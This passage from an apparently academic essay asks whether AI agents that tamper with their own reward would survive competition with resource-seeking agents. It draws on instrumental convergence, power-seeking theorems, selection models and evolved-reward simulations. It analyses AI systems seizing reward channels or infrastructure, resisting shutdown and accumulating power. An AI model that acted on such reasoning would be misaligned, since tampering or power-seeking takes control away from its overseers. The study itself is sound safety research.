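Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reach a similar conclusion from a smaller example. An operator types an AI system's rewards on a keyboard. The system's experience fits equally well both the theory that reward depends on how satisfied the operator is and the theory that reward is whatever number somebody enters at the keyboard. If the second theory is right, the best plan includes taking over the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter add that stable wireheading could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure, an idea they credit to Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. They present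 it as an informal argument.

An ordinary learner in this position would gain by trying the keyboard once to see which theory is correct. Cohen and Hutter instead propose a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible theories predicts. This agent leaves the keyboard alone because seizing it scores badly if reward depends on a satisfied operator. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why more experience of ordinary rewards would not settle the question. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased its designers, and no observation can refute this. In an article for the technology news site The Decoder, they wrote that releasing a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

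These are special cases of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same things because those things are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless explicitly counteracted. The usual list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and gathering resources. An agent that wants only a high number in its own register also has a final goal, and it needs a working register to achieve it.

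### How patience decides the matter

Suppose an agent has found out how to tamper and gets a reward of 1 at every step while it does so. At each step there is a probability p that something destroys it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ<sup>2</sup> times as much, and so on. The agent collects the reward k steps away only if it survives that long, which has probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Tampering at once is therefore worth

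1 + γ(1 − p) + γ<sup>2</sup>(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Alternatively, the agent could first spend n steps on work that earns no reward but lowers the risk from p to q, such as buying a backup power supply. It must survive those n steps, and every later reward arrives n steps later, so working first is worth

(γ(1 − p))<sup>n</sup>/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

Let the risk be 1% per step, and let 50 steps of work cut it to 0.1%. The results for three levels of patience are:

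| Discount factor γ | Delay that halves a reward's value | Tampering at once | Working first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 6,900 steps | 99 | 547 |
| 0.994 | about 115 steps | 63 | 64 |
| 0.9 | about 7 steps | 9.2 | 0.03 |

All three agents have the same goal, face the same dangers and have a roughly 40% chance of being destroyed before they finish the work. The most patient agent accepts that risk because it places such a high value on a safe future. The least patient agent places almost no value on anything 50 steps away. Accepting the risk becomes worthwhile above a discount factor of about 0.994.

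The example assumes that the agent can't tamper and work at the same time. This is reasonable if tampering would alert the operators or blind the agent, but Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker has neither problem. If it can also collect its reward of 1 during the 50 steps of work, it has little reason to skip the work. The most patient agent then gets 587 instead of 99. The least patient one also comes out ahead, but only by about 0.002, so any larger cost of working would outweigh the gain.

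### Agents that would not bother

The simplest reason an inward-turning agent would neglect resources is that it is short-sighted. Cohen and colleagues list short-sightedness, or myopia, among the proposed remedies for tampering, although they have concerns about all the remedies they discuss. Developers have a reason to avoid it, because a system that can't plan far ahead can't do long tasks. Bengio and colleagues note that much research aims to lengthen AI systems' planning horizons.

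An agent might also be content with a limited amount of reward. The limit has to be on the total rather than on the reward per step, because the agents in the example never get more than 1 per step and the patient ones still want as many steps as possible. Suppose an agent wants ten rewards, doesn't mind when they come and has no use for an eleventh. Tampering at once gives it a 91% chance of getting all ten, while working first gives it only 60%, so it tampers at once. If it wanted a thousand, tampering at once would give it a chance of about 0.004% and working first would give it 22%, so it would work first. Wanting only a small total therefore has much the same effect as impatience. It isn't a perfect safeguard, because an agent that is slightly unsure whether it has received its ten rewards could still gain a little by making sure.

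More radically, an agent that can change its reward may also be able to rewrite the code it uses to compare plans, so that every future looks perfect. If it did, it would rank no plan above any other and would have no reason to protect itself.

A far-sighted agent that judges plans by its present code, as in Tomasik's account, would not rush to make itself contented. For the patient agent in the example, becoming contented right away is worth 99, because the rewards stop when something destroys it, while making itself safe first is worth 547. It would therefore secure its future before, perhaps, ceasing to care about it. An agent could still make the change too early by mistake.

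Many agents tamper without any plan. The self-driving car with the faulty GPS receiver has no reason to guard a fault it hasn't detected, and Africa and Ting's self-grading language models may not have known that they were tampering. An agent can also plan for reward and still overlook its own survival. Standard theories of reinforcement learning place the agent outside its environment, and a system built on that assumption may not represent that its reward depends on a particular computer staying intact.

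### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

Some philosophers doubt that arguments from instrumental convergence are much help in predicting what AI systems will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but points out that it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many goals too, but someone who also values fairness and the rule of law doesn't rob a bank to get it.

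Much of the criticism concerns a theorem that Turner and several colleagues published in 2021. They define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most discounted reward an agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is thus the ability to do well later, whatever "well" turns out to mean.

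In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, each of which contains several states. If any assignment of rewards to states is shuffled in every possible way, relatively few of the shuffled versions make shutdown the best choice, because it is a single state. A room with more states does well under more of them. Turner and colleagues prove this in general for any discount factor, and they conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

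Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seizing control, and that the conjecture needs a separate argument. We also learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't make them likely to rob her.

Thorstad also imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the example, a large network of harmless inner states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter and move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps most agents would go, and anyone worried about them could tell them about Dreamland. Or perhaps a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, however many there were. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents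 want, and the theorem is weak evidence that they will avoid shutdown.

This is a good objection to the theorem but a weaker one to the argument about tampering, which doesn't depend on counting possible goals. That argument starts with an agent that wants reward and considers what would help the agent get it. Dreamland is also safe by stipulation, like Nozick's experience machine. If somebody could cut off its electricity, an agent that wanted to stay there for a long time would have a reason to deal with that danger before going in.

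An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, fits the inward-turning agent better. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides the universe into regions that contain resources. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will strip it whenever doing so takes no more resources than it yields and the agent can use the gains to get more of what it values elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to people who are indifferent to coffee beans grinding them up every morning. Thorstad also objects that designers could build agents that do care about the regions where humans live.

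An agent that wants only a high number in its register doesn't care what happens to nearly every region of the world. But it will take resources from those regions only if they are useful to it, and they aren't useful if its reward is already at the maximum and perfectly safe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism and finds some truth in the idea of convergence. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power if it can bring about everything it could before and something else. If we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, it is more likely than not to choose more power. Survival usually counts as having more power, because a living agent can always do nothing and get roughly the result that its death would have brought.

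However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict such choices without information about what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second kind lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should choose the first, because ruling out the bad outcome makes it certain to be happy, while the second would give it only a five in six chance. An agent that likes just one outcome should choose the second, which gives that outcome a chance of a half instead of a third.

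An agent that has successfully tampered with its register resembles the agent that is easy to please. It is satisfied with nearly any future in which the register keeps working, so it has little use for power in general but a strong reason to prevent the few disasters that would stop the register working.

### How much protection is enough

Premise 2 is a comparison, so it could hold even for an agent that works hard to protect itself, as long as it stops sooner than other agents do. Suppose that in the worked example each further 50 steps of unrewarded work cuts the risk by another factor of ten. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 will do five rounds of this work in all, which brings the risk down to one in ten million per step. A sixth round isn't worth the delay, so after the fifth it only tampers. An agent that wanted as much energy as it could get would keep working.

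An inward-turning agent has less reason to stop gathering resources if others can threaten it. A backup generator that was adequate last year may not be enough once a growing rival wants the fuel. An agent that doesn't discount the future, like the one Bengio and colleagues describe, will always find another tenfold cut worth 50 steps of work. But seeking power can also be dangerous. Tarsney expects most agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power to find it tempting, unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are large. In a crowded world where no agent can hope for that much power, seeking power may be riskier than not seeking it.

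The inward-turning agents that neglect resources are those that are impatient, can get enough reward to be satisfied, tampered with their reward by accident, never understood that they could die, or have removed their own concern for the future. Olds's rats and the small learning systems that researchers have tested appear to be of these kinds, while the case that far-sighted tamperers would gather resources rests on theory. But more capable systems can plan further ahead and better understand what their reward depends on, so premise 2 is probably least reliable for the most capable agents.

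## The mathematics of competition between the two types

If all five premises hold, the share of inward-turning agents falls towards zero, though this can take centuries. Fairly small changes to the premises can leave inward-turning agents with a stable share, a majority or the whole population.

### How a small difference in growth adds up

The usual description of selection is the replicator equation,

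dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where x is a type's share of the population, f is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The left-hand side is the speed at which the share changes. In words, a type gains share when it is fitter than the average and loses share when it is less fit. The equation comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what others do. It remains the most widely used equation in that field, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*.

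With only two types, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f<sub>R</sub> − f<sub>I</sub>),

where x is the share of resource-seeking agents, f<sub>R</sub> is their fitness and f<sub>I</sub> is the fitness of inward-turning agents. The share changes slowly while either type is rare and fastest when each has half. The ratio of the two shares, x/(1 − x), is easier to follow because it grows exponentially at the rate f<sub>R</sub> − f<sub>I</sub>.

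The equation also works for shares of resources if f is the growth rate of a type's total holdings. Suppose inward-turning agents hold 99% of all resources and their holdings grow by 4% a year, while resource-seeking agents hold 1% and grow by 5%. The ratio of resource-seeking to inward-turning holdings starts at 1/99 and grows by 1% a year, so the shares are equal after ln(99)/0.01 years, or about 460. After another 460 years the resource-seeking agents hold 99%, even if they take nothing from anyone.

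The head start matters less than the difference in growth rates. If the resource-seeking agents had started with a millionth of all resources instead of a hundredth, they would have needed about 1,380 years to catch up, only three times as long. If they had started with a hundredth but the difference in growth rates had been a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, they would have needed about 4,600 years, ten times as long.

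Growth usually varies from one generation to the next. Lo and Zhao compare types by the average logarithm of their growth factor, and the type with the higher average eventually outnumbers the other by an arbitrarily large factor. This can favour a lineage that produces both kinds of agent. Suppose a resource-seeking copy of an AI system normally leaves two copies, but in one generation out of ten the operators shut down every copy that has been gathering resources. An inward-turning copy always leaves exactly one. A lineage of only resource-seeking copies averages 1.8 new copies per copy but disappears at the first shutdown, while a lineage of only inward-turning copies never grows. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if each copy has an 80% chance of seeking resources and a 20% chance of turning inward. It then multiplies by 1.8 in a normal generation and by 0.2 in a shutdown, so its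 long-run growth is about 44% per generation.

Here the inward-turning copies serve as insurance, and selection keeps them. This works only if the copies act independently, because a lineage whose copies all did the same thing in each generation would gain nothing by mixing.

### Patience and wealth

Economists have a similar result about households. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient households would end up owning all the capital. In 1980 Robert Becker proved that this holds in a steady state if households cannot borrow against future wages.

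The reason is the interest rate. Let γ be a household's discount factor, as in the example of the patient tamperer, and let r be the yearly interest rate. The household keeps its wealth constant when γ(1 + r) = 1, saves when the rate is higher, and draws down its wealth when the rate is lower. The break-even rate is about 4.2% for a discount factor of 0.96 and about 5.3% for 0.95. At 4.7%, the more patient household saves while the other draws down its wealth. As capital builds up it earns less, so the interest rate falls until it reaches 4.2%. At that rate the patient household keeps its wealth constant, but the impatient one goes on drawing down its wealth until it has only its wages. The economist Hayashi notes that if the rate never fell, households would split into a class whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to subsistence and a class whose wealth grows without limit.

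Becker's economy has a fixed set of households that live forever. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let new households enter with no wealth. Under their assumptions about production and preferences, either the most patient households still own all the capital or less patient ones keep some of it.

These results imply that consuming resources puts an agent at a disadvantage, whether it consumes them internally or in the outside world. Electricity spent on a pleasant simulation cannot be invested, and neither can electricity spent on building monuments. If both agents earn the same return, one that spends 4% of its wealth a year on simulations and reinvests the rest will outgrow one that spends 5% a year on monuments. Competition of this sort removes impatient agents, so inward-turning agents lose only if they also consume more.

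### False beliefs

An agent that fakes its own observations may also end up with false beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which investors survive in a market when they disagree about the future. They proved that, under certain conditions, survival depends only on an investor's patience and beliefs, and not on its attitude to risk.

In a later survey, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index,

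ln γ − Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/b(s)),

where p(s) is the true probability of an outcome s and b(s) is the probability that the investor gives it. The sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. An investor whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes, meaning that its consumption falls to zero in the long run. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses the same kind of measure for the growth that AI lineages lose by behaving suboptimally.

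Their main example works like repeated betting on a coin. One asset pays out on heads and another on tails. Each investor consumes a fraction 1 − γ of its wealth and divides the rest between the assets in proportion to how likely it thinks each outcome is. Suppose the coin is fair, but a deluded investor thinks heads has a 60% chance, while an accurate one thinks 50%. Each head multiplies the deluded investor's wealth, relative to the accurate one's, by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.96, so the deluded investor falls behind by about 2% per toss on average.

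Enough patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. If the deluded investor has a discount factor of 0.98 and the accurate one 0.95, their indices are about −0.041 and −0.051, and the deluded investor ends up with all the wealth. But no amount of patience helps an investor that is certain of something false. If it is certain a coin will land heads and bets everything on that, it loses all its wealth the first time the coin lands tails.

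If an agent's delusion box showed it a sunny beach and the agent mistook this for the real weather, it would be at a disadvantage as soon as it had to bet on the weather. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker would not, because it can still see the real weather. False beliefs therefore handicap only some inward-turning agents, and they handicap a resource-seeking agent just as much.

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) measure performance by regret, the growth an investor has lost compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. They prove that an investor survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A learning algorithm whose regret per period falls toward zero can still lose its whole share of the market, because its total regret keeps growing slowly while a better-informed competitor's does not. But if the true model of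 the world is not among those the competitor considers, the competitor's regret grows much faster and it loses its share instead. An agent that stopped learning about the world when it turned inward could survive only while its old beliefs stayed true or its rivals did no better.

Blume and Easley's result depends on several assumptions. Markets must be complete, meaning that investors can bet on every possible outcome. The total supply of goods must also stay within fixed limits, which it does not do in the 460-year example. In one of their counterexamples, the only asset doubles the money invested in it. An accurate investor knows this, but an equally patient optimist expects the money to triple. The optimist therefore saves more, and the accurate investor has no way to bet against the optimist's forecast. The two have equal wealth in the first period, but by the tenth the accurate investor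 has only about 2.5% of the total.

The result also depends on how investors value the future. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, shows that investors with worse beliefs can coexist with better-informed ones, or even dominate them, for a broad range of plausible parameter values. Recursive preferences separate an investor's dislike of risk from its willingness to move consumption between dates (QuantEcon, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*).

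### When descendants turn inward

The replicator equation assumes that offspring are the same type as their parents. This assumption is part of premise 4, and it can fail while the other premises hold, because a resource-seeking agent's descendants may turn inward.

Suppose each resource-seeking agent is replaced by R descendants per generation, and a fraction m of them turn inward. This fraction is the conversion rate. Inward-turning agents neither die nor multiply, and they never turn back. If there are now O resource-seeking agents and I inward-turning ones, then in the next generation there will be

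O′ = R(1 − m)O

I′ = I + RmO.

The outward lineage grows only if R(1 − m) exceeds 1. With R = 1.5, it grows by 20% per generation at m = 0.2 (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2) and shrinks by 10% at m = 0.4 (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Its size stays constant at m = 1 − 1/R, which is one third when R = 1.5.

At m = 0.4, a population of 100 resource-seeking agents shrinks to 90, then 81, and so on until none remain. Along the way, 600 of their descendants turn inward, and these make up the whole final population. The resource-seeking agents multiply faster than the inward-turning ones throughout, but too many of their descendants turn inward for them to maintain their numbers.

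At m = 0.2, starting from 100 resource-seeking agents, both groups grow:

| Generation | Resource-seeking | Inward-turning | Inward-turning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 120 | 30 | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 66 | 31% |
| 5 | 249 | 223 | 47% |
| 10 | 619 | 779 | 56% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 5,601 | 59% |

To find where the share settles, let z = I/O be the number of inward-turning agents for each resource-seeking one. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

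z′ = (z + Rm)/(R(1 − m)).

Once z has stopped changing, z′ = z, and solving for z gives

z = Rm/(R(1 − m) − 1) = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

Inward-turning agents then make up 60% of the population. In general, their share is Rm/(R − 1) whenever the resource-seeking lineage grows.

They reach this majority without leaving any descendants, because the other type keeps supplying new members. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) makes the general point that a trait's growth depends both on the fitness of those who have it and on entry from outside the group.

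Harris's model describes AI systems that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. Long-run success in this model depends on the "lineage exponent", the average factor by which all of a system's descendants together multiply per generation. The number of immediate offspring can be a poor guide to this exponent. A lineage with R = 2 and m = 0.5 only replaces its resource-seeking members, because 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. One with R = 1.5 and m = 0.2 grows by 20% per generation, because 1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2, and eventually far outnumbers the first. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". If mutations are frequent, a very fit strain whose mutants mostly do badly can lose to a less fit strain whose mutants do nearly as well as their parents. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

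Selection may lower the conversion rate if the rate varies between lineages and is inherited. Suppose R is 1.5 for all resource-seeking agents, but 1% of them belong to a lineage with m = 0.1 and the rest to one with m = 0.2. The first lineage grows by 35% per generation and the second by 20%, so they are equal in size after about 39 generations. Eventually almost all agents descend from the first lineage, and the inward-turning share settles at 30% instead of 60%. If there were a lineage with m = 0, the share would fall to zero, which is the conclusion of the original argument.

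Premise 4 must therefore be read as requiring a lineage whose members almost never turn inward, or at least inherited variation from which selection can produce one. It is not enough for some agents to seek resources in every generation.

Harris reaches a parallel result about fitness in general. Without further assumptions, the fitness of self-designing AI systems need not rise over time, because every system might design a slightly worse successor until fitness reached zero. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself, fitness approaches the highest value that any reachable design has. Harris's systems don't communicate or adjust their designs to what others do, so the result leaves out one way a habit of turning inward could spread.

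Selection would have no effect on the conversion rate if the rate were the same for everyone and couldn't be lowered. Some writers on extraterrestrial life assume something close to this when they suggest that every civilization eventually turns inward. The skills that raise R might also help a system find its reward channel and lead it to want to use it. Selection for those skills would then raise the conversion rate m as well, to an extent that depends on the product R(1 − m).

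### Number and resources

The 60% in the example is a share of the agents, not of what they own. If 60 of 100 agents have turned inward and keep one computer each, while the other 40 have 100 computers each, the inward-turning agents are the majority but have only 60 of the 4,060 computers, or about 1.5%.

The choice of what to count can hide the difference between a type's share of the population and its share of computing power. Lo and Zhao define an individual in their model as a fixed amount of computing power, so a large AI system counts as many individuals and the two shares are always equal. Counting deployed systems, or minds, could give a quite different balance in the same data centre.

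The total number of computers matters if the agents compete for electricity, but the number of agents might matter more if each had a vote. Premise 3 is about agents persisting and leaving copies, so the argument only works if agents eventually use their resources to make copies. If an agent keeps accumulating computers but never runs copies of itself on them, its share of the population shrinks even as its share of resources grows.

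### Limits to the competition

Steady growth at 4% or 5% cannot go on for very long. In the 460 years it takes for the shares to become equal, the inward-turning agents' holdings grow about 100 million times and the resource-seeking agents' nearly 10 billion times. If total holdings can grow only a thousandfold, growth stops after about 172 years, when the resource-seeking agents hold only 5%. The shares then stay there permanently if neither type can take resources from the other.

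Whether the shares stay fixed depends on how secure the holdings are. If machines wear out and their owners have to compete for new materials, or if a stronger agent can seize what it wants, the two types can still grow at different rates when the total is constant. One type then grows only as the other shrinks. A full world can therefore freeze the shares or make competition much harsher, depending partly on whether any institution can protect property.

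Separate territories protect an inward-turning agent from being robbed, but its share of all resources can still shrink. An inward-turning civilization on a remote planet may keep its entire energy supply while others settle a million more planets, leaving it with a tiny share of the total. Its share stops falling only if the others run out of room to expand.

Abundance weakens selection when extra resources no longer help an agent survive or leave copies. If every agent can have more computers than it can use, and copying depends on something else, such as the time needed to train a new system, then gathering more computers brings no advantage and premise 3 fails. In the conversion model, abundance has a milder effect, which is to keep existing inward-turning agents alive. Let s be the fraction of them that survive from one generation to the next, which was assumed to be 1 until now. Their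 share then settles at Rm/(R − s). With R = 1.5 and m = 0.2, it is 60% if they all survive, 30% if half of them do, and 20%, made up entirely of new converts, if none does.

### When success depends on how common a type is

A type's fitness may change as the type spreads. The classic example is the Hawk–Dove game, which Tarnita and Traulsen use to introduce the replicator equation. Two animals compete for food. Hawks fight and doves back down. Suppose the food adds 4 to an animal's fitness and a serious injury subtracts 10. Two doves share the food and get 2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each gets −3 on average.

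Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so the population settles at 40% hawks, where both types average a payoff of 1.2. If resource-seeking agents act like hawks and keep fighting each other, and inward-turning agents act like doves and want too little to be worth fighting, the inward-turning agents could last indefinitely.

However, the game only protects agents that back down. A resource-seeking agent could also learn to avoid costly fights and gather resources elsewhere. It would then get a dove's payoff in contests and still grow faster the rest of the time, so it could replace the inward-turning doves.

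Tarnita and Traulsen warn that the replicator equation can give the wrong answer in a limited population if the types also differ in how fast they grow on their own. They use the Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology instead. For type 1 the equation is

dn<sub>1</sub>/dt = n<sub>1</sub>(r<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>11</sub>n<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>n<sub>2</sub>),

where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two populations, r<sub>1</sub> is the growth rate of type 1 when it is rare and alone, and each a is the effect of one type on another. The equation for type 2 has the same form.

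In one of their examples, type 2 strongly harms type 1 (a<sub>12</sub> = −5), while type 1 benefits type 2 (a<sub>21</sub> = 1). Each type also limits its own growth (a<sub>11</sub> = −3 and a<sub>22</sub> = −4). If both have a growth rate of 1, type 2 drives type 1 extinct. But if type 1's growth rate is 1.5, the two coexist, and solving the equations gives type 1 about 18% of the population. Type 1 could be an inward-turning AI system that is small and easy to copy, and type 2 a resource-seeking one that exploits it. A type that loses every encounter can still survive if it has a large enough advantage elsewhere. The inward-turning system here multiplies quickly, so it is an exception to premise 3 rather than a typical inward-turning agent.

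With other values, each type does best where it is already common. Whichever type starts with a large enough share of the population then wins, so a few resource-seeking agents could not spread through an inward-turning population.

### What "outcompeted" can mean

In the strictest sense, a type is outcompeted only if it goes extinct. Extinction is not part of the original argument, and in the conversion model inward-turning agents never go extinct as long as resource-seeking ones keep turning into them.

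A type can also be outcompeted in the sense that its share becomes very small. Harris says that a trait "dies out" when its share tends to zero, even if the number of systems with that trait keeps rising. The inward-turning agents in the 460-year example die out in this sense while growing by 4% a year. In Blume and Easley's model, the total supply of goods is limited, so an investor whose share goes to zero also has less and less to consume. A type with a vanishing share can therefore remain comfortable only if the total keeps growing.

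Some types survive without holding a steady share. Blume and Easley call a survivor "negligible" if it keeps regaining a sizeable share of consumption, but so rarely that the fraction of time it holds that share approaches zero. Harris says a trait "prospers" only if its share eventually stays above some fixed minimum.

Finally, a type may be a majority with little power. The inward-turning agents that make up 60% of the population prosper by Harris's definition, yet they may own 1.5% of the computers and depend on the goodwill or indifference of those who own the rest. One needs the share of resources to predict which agents will control most of the world's energy and matter, and the share of the population to predict how most agents will live. A high conversion rate can raise a type's share of the population while its share of resources falls.

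## Experiments with populations of learning agents

The models in the previous section use growth rates chosen by the modeler, but in a simulated world growth rates can result from what the agents do. The agents learn from reward while they live, die when they run short of energy, and pass on their reward functions if they gather enough energy to reproduce. Such experiments can test whether a reward that agents supply to themselves dies out.

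### Reward as a product of evolution

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulated world of learning agents in 1991. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The first scored how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life, while the second chose the agent's actions and learned to bring about situations with high scores. Evolution therefore shaped what the agents learned to pursue. An agent whose first network gave every situation the same high score would have had nothing to learn and no reason to look for food.

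In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto generalized the idea. They separated the reward function, which a learner uses during its lifetime, from a fitness function, which scores the whole lifetime afterwards. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the worlds the learner might be placed in, and it need not reward the same things that the fitness function counts.

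In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulate an agent on a small grid with two boxes of food. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats. They tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best ones rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. An agent with the best reward function played with them anyway and was ready when food appeared.

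Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents did not stop to eat. So a reward for something other than fitness can raise fitness if it is small enough, but lower it if it is too large. The agents in this experiment had no offspring, because the researchers did the selecting themselves.

### Evolved rewards for food and movement

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates a population in which selection happens through births and deaths. The agents are discs that push themselves around a flat, walled world and eat any food they touch with their front side. Each food item gives an agent 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.001 units per step to stay alive and about 0.002 more when pushing at full force. It therefore needs to eat every thousand steps if it sits still, or about every 300 if it always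 pushes at full force.

An agent's risk of death at each step is the sum of a term that grows as its energy falls and a term that grows exponentially with its age. Its chance of having a child rises with its energy. It reproduces without a partner, only when there is free space nearby, and gives the child 40% of its energy. Premise 3, that resources decide which agents persist and leave copies, is therefore built into the rules of this world.

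The reward at each step is

w<sub>food</sub> × n + 0.01 × w<sub>act</sub> × |a|,

where n is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and |a| is the strength of its push. The weights w<sub>food</sub> and w<sub>act</sub> stay fixed for life and can be negative. A child inherits its parent's weights with random changes, which are usually small but occasionally large. It does not inherit anything its parent has learned. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and has to find out for itself how to get reward.

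Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero, so at first they had almost no preferences. After ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was positive in nearly all agents in all five runs. Most of these food weights were above 4, on a scale from −10 to 10.

In three runs, the weight for movement became slightly negative, as Kanagawa and Doya had expected, since a mild dislike of effort saves energy. In the other two, it became strongly positive, so these agents got a great deal of reward simply for exerting themselves.

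Rewards evolved less when food was easier to get. In a world a quarter smaller, where food was denser, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step and lived about 19 times as long. Their food weights were only slightly positive, and their movement weights showed no clear trend. Almost nothing evolved when the food was always near the centre of the world, which also made it easy to find. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that too much food can stop evolution, because agents survive whatever their rewards are. This matches the mathematical prediction that abundance weakens selection. Longer lives probably also meant fewer generations in the same number of steps, which would have slowed evolution even if selection had been just as strong.

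### Why the movement reward lasted

Of the rewards in this world, the one for movement comes closest to a reward that agents can give themselves. It depends only on how hard an agent pushes, so an agent can collect it at any moment, and pushing against a wall earns as much as crossing the field. If the two weights are equal, a hundred steps at full force earn at least as much reward as a meal. An agent that ate just often enough to keep pushing at full force would get at least three quarters of its reward from pushing. The reward for movement was still present at the end of two runs out of five, although selection might have been expected to remove it quickly.

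Kanagawa and Doya guess that the reward for movement helps the young. A newborn has no skills and may not find food for a long time, so a reward for food alone gives it nothing to learn from. A reward for movement gets it moving at once, and where food is scattered at random, a moving agent will eventually run into some. They add that the same reward could hinder an agent that has learned to forage, and suggest that rewards may need to change between childhood and adulthood.

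If they are right, the reward lasted because the agents rewarded themselves for an action that also happened to find food. The agents also had a strong reward for food, so they had a reason to stop and eat what they found. Writing to a reward register doesn't help an agent find food, and neither does the button in Metoyer's single-learner experiment, which relieved an agent's needs without moving it.

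In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Kanagawa and Doya put the food in a patch that moved to the next corner of the world after every thousand meals. Agents lived about as long as before, but the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya think learning where to go matters more when food is concentrated in one place, and that this favours rewards that save energy. Moving for its own sake would then be less useful.

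The agents also had enough energy to survive the pushing that this reward encouraged. When Kanagawa and Doya made pushing use 50% more energy, the population died out in five of ten trial runs, and when they doubled the energy it used, the population died out in all ten. These were short trials to find workable settings, so they don't show which weights would have evolved in a harsher world. They do suggest that the agents had only a limited amount of energy to waste.

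Selection left other odd rewards in place too. In one version of the world, some of the food was poisonous and reduced an agent's energy by about half a unit. The reward weight for eating poison was still positive in most runs. The weight for normal food was larger, which seems to have been enough to keep the agents alive. Selection acts on an agent's whole set of rewards, so a harmful reward can survive alongside a useful one if it does little enough damage.

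### Predators and prey

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added a second species that preys on the first. Prey eat food as before, and a predator that catches a prey gets 60% of its energy. Both species have evolving reward weights for seeing prey and predators nearby, in addition to the rewards for eating and movement. Each run started with 150 prey and 10 predators and lasted about ten million steps, or roughly 500 generations of prey and 50 of predators. The main runs averaged about 349 prey and 23 predators.

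In this harsher test, the weight on the reward for movement stayed positive among prey in all five runs. Among predators it was positive in some runs and negative in others. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to predators having fewer chances to feed and therefore a greater need to save energy. Whether a self-supplied reward is useful can therefore depend on how an agent lives.

In most runs prey evolved a dislike of seeing predators, but in two of the five runs most prey found the sight rewarding. These prey also found it strongly rewarding to be near one another, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have made individual fear less necessary. In another run the prey split about halfway through into a lineage that stayed in groups and a more solitary one that turned away from predators. The solitary lineage became the larger one only between eight and nine million steps, so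 a seemingly dangerous preference can take a long time to disappear.

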